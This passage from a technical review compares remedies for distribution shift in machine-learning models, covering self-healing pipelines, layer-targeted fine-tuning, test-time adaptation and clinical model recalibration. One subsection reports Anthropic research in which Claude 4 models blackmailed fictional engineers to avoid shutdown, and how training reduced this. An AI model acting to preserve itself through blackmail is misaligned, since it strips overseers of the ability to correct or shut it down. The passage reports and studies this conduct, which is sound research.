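The researchers also measured the quality of H-LLM's diagnoses directly. They corrupted one of eight columns and asked the system for the probability that each column was responsible. They scored its answer by the KL divergence between the truth and the answer, which is 0 for a perfect answer, 0.92 for one that gives the correct column 40%, and 2.08 for one that gives all eight columns equal probability. The diagnoses became more accurate as the corrupted values became more extreme and more numerous.

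This measure can also give a good score to an answer made without evidence. In a further experiment, Rauba and colleagues corrupted several columns and divided the true probability equally among them. If n of the eight columns are corrupt, an answer that treats all eight alike scores ln(8/n), which is 2.08 for one column, 0.69 for four and zero, a perfect score, for all eight. When every column was corrupt, H-LLM had no useful evidence, so it gave the uniform answer and scored perfectly. The task was also easier than the one engineers face, because H-LLM only had to identify which column contained a fault, not decide whether the change was a fault at all.

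An ablation study, which removes one part of a system at a time, comes closer to measuring how much a diagnosis helps. Accuracy was 52% without self-healing and 76% with the full system. Without the diagnosis, GPT-4 proposed remedies that made no sense, and accuracy fell back to 52%. Without the backtesting window, the system applied its first suggestion unchecked and reached 62%.

Removing the diagnosis also removed the system's ability to generate useful remedies, so the 24-point loss doesn't show that the diagnosis itself was essential. A better control would have kept a fixed list of remedies, such as retraining, deleting outliers and rescaling columns, and tested each one on the backtesting window. If that control also reached 76%, the benefit would come from trial and error rather than from knowing the cause.

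The version without testing partly shows how much accuracy is lost when the choice of remedy is imperfect. An unchecked diagnosis still improved accuracy by 10 points, but checking the alternatives added another 14. These figures do not measure the harm from a confidently wrong diagnosis, because the unchecked remedies helped on average and the results table does not report the worst cases.

Testing is less reliable when the sample is small. With 100 labeled cases, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. In one example, GPT-4 proposed 19 filters, so the best-scoring one may have come first partly by chance. Rauba and colleagues varied the window from 10 to 100,000 cases and found that larger windows led to better choices.

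H-LLM's advantage was also smaller against stronger competitors. On the diabetes task, a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as new cases arrive, averaged 70% accuracy (standard deviation 10 points), compared with 76% for H-LLM (8 points). The benefit of self-healing also depended on the type of model. On the weather data, it raised the accuracy of linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear classifier, from 47% to 77%, but raised XGBoost's only from 67% to 71%. A random forest retrained on a sliding window reached 70% without a diagnosis, compared with 72% with H-LLM.

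None of these experiments included DRO as a remedy. It would have been a poor choice for the multiplied columns, which could be repaired exactly, but a reasonable candidate after the relation between inputs and diabetes changed. A fuller test would mix data faults with real changes and let the system choose among repair, retraining and a robust objective. It would also need to include cases where labels arrive too late for a backtest. In the music-streaming example, the company must decide whether falling activity is real before it knows which subscribers have left, so it could not use those outcomes to catch a wrong diagnosis in time.

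## Controlled experiments on which model updates suit which shift

When researchers already know the cause of a shift, they can apply different updates to copies of the same model and measure how much a correct diagnosis would help and a wrong one would hurt. Most of these experiments use neural networks, because engineers can retrain some of a network's parameters and freeze the rest.

### Matching the retrained layers to the shift

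In a neural network that classifies images, the early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and colors, the middle layers combine these into parts of objects, and the last layer converts the resulting features into a score for each class. Engineers with little new data have usually retrained only the last few layers. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested retraining one contiguous group of layers anywhere in the network while freezing the others.

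A network with two layers shows why the best choice should depend on the shift:

$$f(x)=v^\top\phi(Bx)$$

B contains the first layer's weights, v contains the last layer's, and φ replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a fault changes every input from x to Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and the outcomes stay the same. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ cancels the fault exactly. For example, if a database error swaps two columns, swapping the matching columns of B repairs the network. Changing only v may not be enough, because the first layer may have lost information that the last layer needs.

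Now suppose the inputs stay the same but every outcome is multiplied by t. Replacing v with tv corrects for this shift. Changing B may not, because no choice of B can produce a negative output if all the weights in v are positive.

Freezing layers that are already correct also prevents retraining from making them worse. For example, suppose the model f = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) has v = 1, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0 after training on data in which x₂ was always zero. The true relation in the target is y = x₁ + 3x₂, and the only new example has x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and y = 3. Retraining only b₁ and b₂ by gradient descent sets b₂ to 3, which makes the model correct for every input. If v can change too, small gradient steps lead to v ≈ 1.88 and b₂ ≈ 1.59. The model then fits the new example but multiplies x₁ by 1.88, although the correct multiplier is still 1. Lee and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen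 in larger linear networks when target examples are scarce.

They then compared updates on seven image datasets, using a small labeled sample from each target. They retrained each group of layers separately, and "best block" in the table is the group that did best.

| Dataset | Change in the target | No update | All layers | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corrupted images | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
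| ImageNet-C | Corrupted images | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 | New subtypes of each class | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes of each class | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip | Every label replaced by another | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | Background no longer indicates the class | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | Gender no longer indicates hair color | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

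Retraining only the first block worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for new subtypes, and the last layer for the three datasets where the link between features and labels had changed. But most of the improvement came from having labeled target data. Retraining only the best block beat retraining everything by 0.4 to 7.9 percentage points, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 images this advantage shrank as the target sample grew.

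Two natural shifts gave similar results. On tissue images from different hospitals, retraining only the earliest layer raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%, compared with 92.3% for retraining the whole model. On satellite images from different regions and years, retraining the last three attention blocks gave 44.9% accuracy, compared with 38.9% for the whole model and 36.0% for the earliest layer.

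### The cost of retraining the wrong layers

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues damaged one part of a network by adding noise to its weights, and then retrained each part in turn:

| Damaged part | Retraining that part | Retraining everything | Worst choice of a single part |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 87.8% | 33.7% |
| Second block | 92.6% | 91.9% | 27.7% |
| Third block | 92.1% | 92.0% | 27.2% |
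| Last layer | 91.8% | 91.3% | 37.4% |

Retraining only the right part of the model beat retraining everything by at most 4.7 points, whereas the worst choice lost between 54 and 65 points. If the damage could only be in the first block or the last layer, an engineer would need to be about 92% sure it was in the first block before retraining that block alone had a higher expected accuracy than retraining everything. Real shifts are rarely this localized, so a wrong choice probably loses less accuracy in practice. A loss this large would also be obvious from 100 labeled test cases.

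Trying every block takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues also tested a rule that needs only one run in total. It gives each set of parameters a learning rate based on the ratio ‖g‖/‖θ‖, where g is the gradient of the loss and θ the parameters' current values. The rule matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all seven datasets, by up to 1.8 points, but usually did worse than fine-tuning only the best block.

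A later test casts doubt on using gradients to choose which layers to repair. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, divided an image classifier into seven groups of layers and retrained each of the 35 possible sets of three groups to correct its mistakes. The set with the largest gradients on misclassified images ranked 11th, which a random choice would often match. Small gradients were more informative, because retraining the groups that had them tended to do the most harm. The experiment corrected ordinary test errors rather than a distribution shift, so it casts more doubt on the general method than on Lee and colleagues' particular result.

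### Later tests on robots and physical simulations

Robot-control models are a further test because their parts have distinct jobs. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They retrained each part of each model separately and measured how far its parameters moved. Changes in lighting and color mostly affected the vision encoder, which processes images. Reworded instructions affected the language part, and unfamiliar objects affected both the vision encoder and the part that produces movements. The pattern was the same in all five models.

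When several shifts happened at once, however, concentrating the trainable parameters in one part of the model was a mistake. With the same number of trainable parameters, the largest model completed 56.1% of simulated tasks when all the parameters were in the most affected part, and 62.4% when they were spread evenly. Dividing them in proportion to each part's estimated need gave 73.4%, close to the 74.6% from retraining the whole model. Dividing them randomly gave only 42.8%.

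On a real robot arm, the benefit of targeted updates also depended on the shift. With reworded instructions, the robot succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts after targeted updates, 7 after evenly spread updates of about the same size, and 22 after full retraining. When objects blocked the camera's view of the target, the estimated need for updates was spread over many layers, and targeting had no clear advantage.

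Small updates can fail in physical simulations. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studies networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. For new geometries, retraining only the normalization and output layers, or 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training a new network from scratch. An adapter that added 5% more parameters and left the old ones frozen had an error of 0.0412 on one target, compared with 0.0387 for full retraining. These comparisons used a single draw of the data, but they suggest that a small update fails when the shift requires features that the network never learned.

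### Retraining the last layer against misleading correlations

The Waterbirds dataset pairs most waterbirds with water backgrounds and most landbirds with land. A model trained on it can do well on average by relying on the background, but fail on a waterbird photographed on land. Before 2022, many researchers thought that such a model had learned poor features and that fixing it required retraining the whole network.

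Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the network had learned to recognize the birds, not only their backgrounds. An ordinary model's accuracy in its worst group rose from 73.8% on the usual images to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The network started from weights trained on ImageNet, which probably helped, although they found similar results on several datasets without this step.

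If the features are good, only the last layer's weights need to change. Suppose that layer computes a waterbird score of 1 × bird + 2 × background, where each feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on land scores −1 and is misclassified as a landbird. Changing the weights to 2 and 1 raises its score to +1, which classifies it correctly without changing how the network recognizes birds or backgrounds.

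Kirichenko and colleagues' method, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a network normally, then replaces its last layer with a new one fitted on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The next table compares it with ERM and group DRO, which both train the whole network. Models predict whether one sentence contradicts another in MultiNLI and whether a comment is toxic in CivilComments.

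| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new last layer | Worst group, group DRO | Mean, ERM | Mean, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining one layer thus did about as well as group DRO but needed group labels only for the small dataset, not for all the training data. It also lowered mean accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. As with group DRO, this trade-off is worthwhile only if small groups have become more common or should count for more than their share of the training data.

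Later research attributed the gains from last-layer retraining to better group balance in the retraining data. Some studies had found gains even when these data had the same imbalance as the original training data, which suggested that retraining the layer helped in itself. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the ratio of small to large groups separately in the two training stages, from 1 to 20 up to equal sizes. Retraining the last layer clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original data, and hurt when they were worse balanced. Training the whole network on data with the same balance gave a similar worst-group accuracy.

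The earlier gains came from hidden forms of balancing. One method, for example, gave extra weight to cases the original model got wrong, many of which belonged to small groups. Last-layer retraining is therefore mainly a way to apply a correction to the data with little compute. Diagnosing which groups are underrepresented matters more than choosing which layer to retrain.

The method also has limits on less artificial data. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that, on medical data, it could improve the worst group's accuracy but left the model susceptible to misleading correlations.

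### How models update without labels

All of these updates require labels from the target or a balanced dataset, whereas test-time adaptation needs only unlabeled inputs. In the usual setting, described in *Discover Your Neighbors* (2024), the model receives a batch of inputs, updates itself, makes its predictions and discards the batch. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers on such methods. Many of these methods re-estimate normalization statistics, minimize entropy, or do both.

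Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal feature z:

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

During training, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the current batch, and γ and β are learned parameters. After deployment, the model ordinarily uses fixed values of μ and σ saved from training. Re-estimation replaces them with values from the new batch. If a camera that produces darker images lowers a feature by the same amount in every image, subtracting the new mean cancels the change.

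Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the model gives class k the probability p_k, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

A prediction of 60% cat and 40% dog has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. Tent, a widely used method from 2021, re-estimates μ and σ, then adjusts γ and β slightly to reduce the average entropy of the batch's predictions. *Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning* (2023) explains that such methods use the model's own predictions in place of labels. This can work when the model is right more often than not, because making its predictions more confident then mostly reinforces correct ones.

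Both techniques suit corrupted images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) retests three standard methods on CIFAR-10-C and confirms that minimizing entropy improves accuracy, and improves it much more when the corruption is more severe.

### When unlabeled updates hurt

A simple example shows how re-estimation can go wrong. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs with one feature, which averages 2 for cats and 0 for dogs and has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. Half the training images show cats, so the saved mean is 1. After normalization, the network predicts "cat" for positive values and "dog" for negative ones.

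| New images | Mean in the batch | Errors with the saved mean | Errors with the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cats, no other change | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Half cats, all values lowered by 3 | −2 | 50% | 2% |
| 90% cats, no other change | 1.8 | 2% | 31% |
| All cats, no other change | 2 | 2% | 50% |

Re-estimation fully corrects the darkened images. But it adjusts for every change in the mean as if the images' appearance had changed, so it also wrongly adjusts a batch that only contains more cats. As in the earlier disease example, we can't tell which kind of shift occurred from the unlabeled inputs alone.

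Small batches cause a related problem. In a batch of one image, the feature's mean equals its value, so the normalized value is always zero and carries no information. In real image networks, the mean is also taken over positions within the image, so some information survives. Other types of normalization avoid the problem by computing their statistics within each image.

Minimizing entropy does not rule out useless models. For example, a model that is 100% certain every image shows a cat has zero entropy, the lowest possible value. *REALM* (2023) attributes failures of entropy minimization to noisy samples and describes earlier methods that skip unreliable samples to keep the updates stable.

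Errors can also accumulate over a long stream of inputs, because each update builds on the previous one. Lee and colleagues tested this with a method that makes several altered copies of each image, averages the model's predictions for them and updates the model to reduce the entropy of that average. They reset the model after every image in one version and kept the updates in the other.

| Parameters updated | CIFAR-10-C, reset | CIFAR-10-C, kept | ImageNet-C, reset | ImageNet-C, kept |
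|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Early layers | 69.0% | 75.5% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

When updates from earlier images were kept, updating all the parameters made the ImageNet-C model collapse, while updating the early layers gave the best result on both datasets. Updating early layers therefore suited corrupted images even without labels, but choosing the wrong parameters was far more harmful in this setting. Resetting the model prevented the collapse but lost most of the benefit of learning from earlier images.

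Researchers now test these methods under less favorable conditions. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) contrasts "mild" tests, in which each batch has one type of corruption and a random mix of classes, with "wild" ones that involve changing class balance, single images or mixed shifts. Deployed systems also often have to handle consecutive inputs that resemble each other. *ADVMEM* (2025) introduces a benchmark of video frames in which the same object appears many times in a row. The performance of most existing methods dropped severely on it.

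Tent can also have almost no effect. In one comparison from *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), it changed accuracy from 77.05% to 77.00% on randomly ordered inputs, and from 76.98% to 76.94% when consecutive inputs tended to be alike. Smoothing the predictions using the order of the inputs raised accuracy from 76.92% to 80.62% when consecutive inputs were most alike. It slightly lowered accuracy on randomly ordered inputs, so engineers would need to know whether consecutive inputs tend to be alike before using it.

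Unlabeled updates also cannot fix a pure concept shift such as CIFAR-Flip, where only the labels change, because minimizing entropy would only make the model more confident in its wrong answers. Attackers can exploit a model that learns from whatever it receives by sending it hostile inputs.

### Effects of retraining on the original population

An update that works on the target can make the model worse on the source. This matters when a hospital adds patients from a second site but still treats its original ones. *TRACE* limits how much the average loss on the source can change when a new model, trained on target data, replaces the old one:

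$$\big|R_P(f_{\text{new}})-R_P(f_{\text{old}})\big|\le G_{\text{old}}+G_{\text{new}}+\big|\hat R_P(f_{\text{old}})-\hat R_Q(f_{\text{new}})\big|+\big|R_Q(f_{\text{new}})-R_P(f_{\text{new}})\big|$$

R_P and R_Q are average losses on the source and target, and a hat marks a loss measured on training data. Each G is the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new cases from the same distribution. The third term compares the two models' training losses, and the last measures how differently the new model performs on the two populations.

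Suppose both gaps are zero. The old model has a loss of 0.10 on the source, and the new one has a loss of 0.12 on the target and 0.18 on the source. The limit is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08, which equals the actual increase in source loss. If the new model's loss on the source were 0.10 instead, the limit would be 0.04 even though the source loss had not increased. Because the limit can exceed the actual increase, a high value doesn't prove harm, but it is a reason to test the new model on source cases.

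To avoid needing new source labels, the method estimates the effect of the shift from the distance between the two sets of inputs and the models' sensitivity to input changes, and the effect of retraining from the average difference between the two models' outputs on target inputs. The researchers tested a score based on these two quantities on 20 candidate replacements for a model trained on photographs, each fine-tuned on sketches. The score's rank correlation with the actual harm was 0.94, and at one chosen threshold it separated harmful updates from harmless ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. A simple baseline based on the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.98, so the score's advantage on this task was small.

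A second test shows why such a score should not replace direct measurement. The researchers compared two ways of choosing which paintings to label and add to the training data. With one, the difference between the old and new models' outputs rose from 28 to 67 as they added labels, and the change in source loss grew from 3.35 to 4.48. They interpret this as a sign of harmful instability. But with the other, the output difference stayed near 45 and the change in source loss ended higher, at 5.11. The theory also assumes a covariate shift, so its guarantees don't apply if P(Y|X) has changed.

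### Narrow and broad retraining of a language model

Targeted retraining can also fix the cases that revealed a problem while leaving the underlying problem in place. Anthropic encountered this after tests in which its Claude 4 language models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes: training that accidentally rewarded such behavior, side effects of training for other skills, and gaps in the safety training.

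They concluded that gaps in the safety training were mostly responsible. Almost all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas the tests had the model act on its own with software tools. In the terms used for other shifts, the target (the tests) contained kinds of inputs that the source (the safety training) lacked. Better safety data improved the model's behavior, and further reinforcement learning did not undo the improvement, as it might have if reinforcement learning had caused the problem.

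The most direct remedy was to train on cases like the test. The researchers generated scenarios in which an AI could achieve its goal unethically, and kept about 10,000 responses in which it did not. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on them only reduced misbehavior in three kinds of test scenario from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario, using temporary instructions that led the model to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) reduced it to about 1%. The scenarios and the choice to behave well were the same in both datasets, so the difference came from the quality of the responses.

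Three million tokens of a dataset less similar to the test gave the same improvement as the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. In this smaller dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model neither uses tools nor has anything to gain. On a separate automated audit covering a wider range of behavior, training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior. The model trained on advice had the best overall score.

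Making the training data unlike the test was not enough by itself. The researchers produced the advice by having a model rewrite each draft response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%, almost as high as without the training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail.

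Training a model on cases similar to a test also makes passing that test weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence of the cause. Those experiments used older models and a limited set of audits, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of the training data generalized so well.

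## Retrospective studies of clinical prediction models

Hospital records are dated, so researchers can simulate a model's use over time. They train it on patients from one period, run it on later patients, and apply an update when staff would have had the data for it. The outcomes are already recorded, and hospitals often know when they changed a laboratory test or opened a new ward. These simulations provide evidence on how often a simple fix is enough, whether robust training works better than plain retraining on recent data, and whether knowing the cause of a shift changes the choice of remedy.

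### Separating changes in patients from changes in data supply

The University of Michigan's hospital ran a model live for a year, and researchers later reran it on stored records from the same year. The model is a logistic regression trained on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017. Each day it estimates a patient's risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. Between July 2020 and June 2021 it scored 26,864 stays, 188 of which led to an infection. The scores could not affect treatment because staff did not see them.

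Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, compared these live predictions with the model's results on 25,341 stays from the year before. They also extracted the 2020–21 data a second time, from the research database that had supplied the training data. The two extractions describe the same patients, so any difference in performance between them comes from the data supply, which the paper calls infrastructure shift. If p is a performance measure, the total gap splits exactly:

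$$p_{\text{19–20}}-p_{\text{20–21, live}}=\underbrace{\big(p_{\text{19–20}}-p_{\text{20–21, stored}}\big)}_{\text{change over time}}+\underbrace{\big(p_{\text{20–21, stored}}-p_{\text{20–21, live}}\big)}_{\text{infrastructure}}$$

| Measure (95% interval) | 2019–20, stored data | 2020–21, stored data | 2020–21, live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 (0.744–0.815) | 0.783 (0.755–0.815) | 0.767 (0.737–0.801) |
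| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 (0.161–0.165) | 0.186 (0.184–0.188) | 0.189 (0.186–0.191) |

The AUROC fell by 0.011. Change over time improved it by 0.005, and the live data supply reduced it by 0.016, so the paper's abstract names infrastructure as the main cause of the performance gap. However, the 95% interval for the gap runs from a fall of 0.056 to a rise of 0.033, so there may have been no real loss. In contrast, the Brier score worsened by 0.025 (interval 0.016 to 0.110), almost entirely because of change over time. The diagnosis for a single model can therefore depend on whether its users need a good ranking of patients or accurate probabilities.

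The Brier scores are also very high for such a rare outcome. Predicting a risk of 0.7% for every patient would have given a score of about 0.007. The study scored each stay by its highest daily risk estimate, and these estimates were evidently far too high in both years. Almost any recalibration would have removed more error than the shift added.

To find the source of the infrastructure gap, Ötles and colleagues replaced one group of live features at a time with the stored version. They used the first half of the live period, when the AUROC was 0.769. Replacing patients' medication history raised it to 0.787, current medications to 0.774, and locations within the hospital to 0.772. Replacing vital signs lowered it to 0.766. They gave no confidence intervals for these differences, and half a year probably contained fewer than 100 infections, so the ranking is only a guide to where engineers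 should look first.

The team found two causes. First, the live and stored pipelines processed the same location codes differently, which engineers can correct by running the same software in both. Second, some entries change after staff first record them. For example, doctors often cancel or alter medication orders, so the team switched to records of the drugs patients actually received, which arrive later but change less. Retraining on more data from the research database would have fixed neither mismatch, because the model would still have learned from one version of the data and received another in use. The study does not report how much the repairs improved the live model.

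### How often recalibration is enough

Logistic recalibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities with two numbers:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=a+b\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}$$

The intercept a raises or lowers every risk, and the slope b spreads the risks out or draws them closer together. The simplest version keeps b at 1 and estimates only a. If a is −0.69, for example, all odds halve, so a risk of 20% becomes 11% and a risk of 50% becomes 33%. Whenever b is positive, the patients' ranking by risk stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

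Estimating an intercept takes little data. For a rare outcome, its standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, so with the 188 infections at Michigan, the correction to the odds would typically be off by about 7%. Refitting the same model would mean estimating 8,070 feature weights from those 188 infections.

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) proposed a statistical test for choosing between such updates. The test weighs the new sample's evidence for a larger update against the risk of overfitting. *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) used a related test that also works for non-regression models. The study compared three policies on past data: never updating, refitting every year, and following the test. The test mostly recommended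 occasional recalibration, and following it gave better calibrated predictions than either fixed policy.

In earlier simulations by the same group, the test generally selected no update when nothing had changed. When only the mix of patients had changed, it selected either no update or a modest recalibration. It selected an intercept correction when the outcome rate had changed and a refit when the relation between predictors and outcome had changed. These choices are close to what a correct diagnosis would support, but the test does not need to identify the cause. It compares the candidate updates, balancing accuracy against simplicity. On records from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, small samples sometimes led it to select a simpler update than later performance justified.

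Other retrospective studies also favor small updates. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* used lung-transplant records from 2010 to 2015. Every updating strategy did better than leaving the model unchanged. Neither routine refitting nor the closed testing procedure did better than recalibration, and both often needed much more data to match it.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* followed a model that predicted whether hospitalized COVID-19 patients would survive for 28 days. The researchers updated it whenever its average calibration error over the latest 2,000 patients exceeded 3 percentage points. Each updating method reduced this error by about 10 points, with similar AUROCs. Changing only the intercept worked almost as well as full logistic recalibration.

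*Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updating slightly worsened calibration in simulations where the event rate stayed constant. When the event rate drifted, updating corrected the calibration but did not improve the ranking of patients. No single method was best in the study's real example.

Recalibration matched or beat refitting in most of these comparisons, which is good evidence for trying recalibration first when a model's predicted risks are too high or too low on average. For example, a Veterans Affairs model for kidney injury after a heart procedure overestimated risk on average. Across 90,295 procedures from 2013 to 2019, 75 injuries occurred for every 100 that the model predicted (interval 74 to 77).

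The evidence does not cover models that have begun to rank patients badly. The best available update may also be inadequate. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that the selection tests look for statistically significant differences between updates but do not check whether the chosen one restores enough performance for clinical use.

### Robust training compared with newer data

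The most direct clinical test of robust training is *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, the intensive-care study described in the first section. It used records from 2008 to 2019 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Neural networks predicted death, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator from data available four hours after admission. Each three-year period contained between about 5,400 and 10,300 patients, depending on the task.

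The size of the shift varied by task and was largest for sepsis, where the AUROC in 2017–2019 was 0.090 lower (95% interval 0.080 to 0.101) for a model trained on data from 2008 to 2010.

The researchers then trained several kinds of model on the same records from 2008 to 2016. Group DRO treated the three-year periods as its groups. Other methods were designed to learn internal features whose distribution, or relation to the outcome, was stable across periods. Some also used unlabeled records from 2017 to 2019. None was consistently better than ordinary training (ERM). A few models were significantly better and others significantly worse, but the paper describes all the differences as small.

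Newer data helped more. On the task with the largest gain, extending ordinary training from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised the AUROC by 0.049 (0.041 to 0.057). Models trained only on 2017–2019 beat the ones trained on 2008–2016 by up to 0.071 (0.062 to 0.081), even though they had fewer than half as many training patients. For sepsis, the study translated the results into errors per 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019:

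| Training | Missed cases, of 11 with sepsis | False alarms, of 89 without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2008–2010 | 5 | 32 |
| Ordinary, 2008–2016 | 3 | 29 |
| Adversarial, 2008–2016 plus unlabeled 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| Ordinary, 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

At a fixed risk threshold of 10%, training on the newest data (2017–2019) mainly reduced false alarms, and the resulting model missed one more patient with sepsis than the model trained on 2008–2016. The results for models trained on 2017–2019 are also a ceiling, because the researchers tested them on other patients from the same three years, and a hospital in early 2017 would have had almost none of that training data.

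The robust methods may have failed because practice in 2017–2019 did not resemble any mixture of the three training periods. The researchers also chose each method's strength by its performance on patients from 2014 to 2016, which tended to select weak settings that barely altered training, although stronger settings did no better. As in the earlier benchmarks, nobody diagnosed the shift before applying robust training, so the study is evidence only against using it as a routine precaution.

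A follow-up, *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, studied a different remedy, pretraining networks on many unlabeled patient records.

### Updating after an alarm at seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used 2010 to 2020 records from general medicine wards at the seven Toronto hospitals mentioned in the first section. They trained a neural network on records up to 2018 to predict death within two weeks, and used those from 2019 and 2020 to simulate deployment. Their detector compares the distributions of the model's predictions on old and new data, so it doesn't require data on which patients died.

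The detector flagged some known changes but not others. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage. It did find shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and these shifts lowered the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12 (standard deviation 0.03). Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but a 14-day moving window detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

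The study also compared ways of training a model for several sites. Models trained at academic hospitals transferred well to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer well to academic ones. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by 0.04 at both academic hospitals (SD 0.02) and community hospitals (SD 0.04). Training on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 (SD 0.03) at community hospitals, which is too close to 0.04 to show that matching the hospital type was better. Adding more community data steadily worsened performance at academic hospitals. At one academic hospital, the best approach was to leave out the data from one particular other hospital, which could not have been predicted from hospital types alone.

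For the simulated deployment, Subasri and colleagues retrained the model either at fixed intervals or when the detector raised an alarm. Retraining after alarms worked better. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, and longer training made the network forget older patterns. The paper reports an AUROC 0.44 higher than that of an unchanged model during the pandemic (standard deviation 0.02, P = 0.007). The direction of this result is more credible than its size, which is hard to believe. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than chance. Elsewhere in the study, the model's AUROCs for groups of diagnoses ranged from 0.75 to 0.87.

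In the replay, an alarm triggered retraining without any diagnosis, so the model received the same kind of update whether the cause was a virus or a change in blood-test orders. The study therefore shows that an alarm can improve the timing of retraining, but it does not show whether identifying the cause would have led to a better remedy. For the changes in test orders, one alternative would have been a model that relied less on those tests.

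### Diagnosing why fairness failed to transfer

A diagnosis can also show that a planned remedy will fail. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied models that treated age groups or sexes similarly in the source but not in the target. Their method starts from a causal graph, like the causal framework for healthcare described earlier, and then tests whether the move from source to target directly affects each variable.

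The method weights the cases so that a variable's direct causes have the same distribution in both places, then tests whether the variable still differs. Suppose that in each of two countries, a skin condition affects 5% of younger patients and 15% of older patients. If 20% of patients are older in the first country and 40% in the second, the overall rates are 7% and 9%. After weighting for age, the rates agree, so the shift affects age but does not directly affect the condition.

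The first example was a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states and applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as accurate if the correct condition was among the model's top three suggestions. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 percentage points in the US data to 12.86 in the Colombian data.

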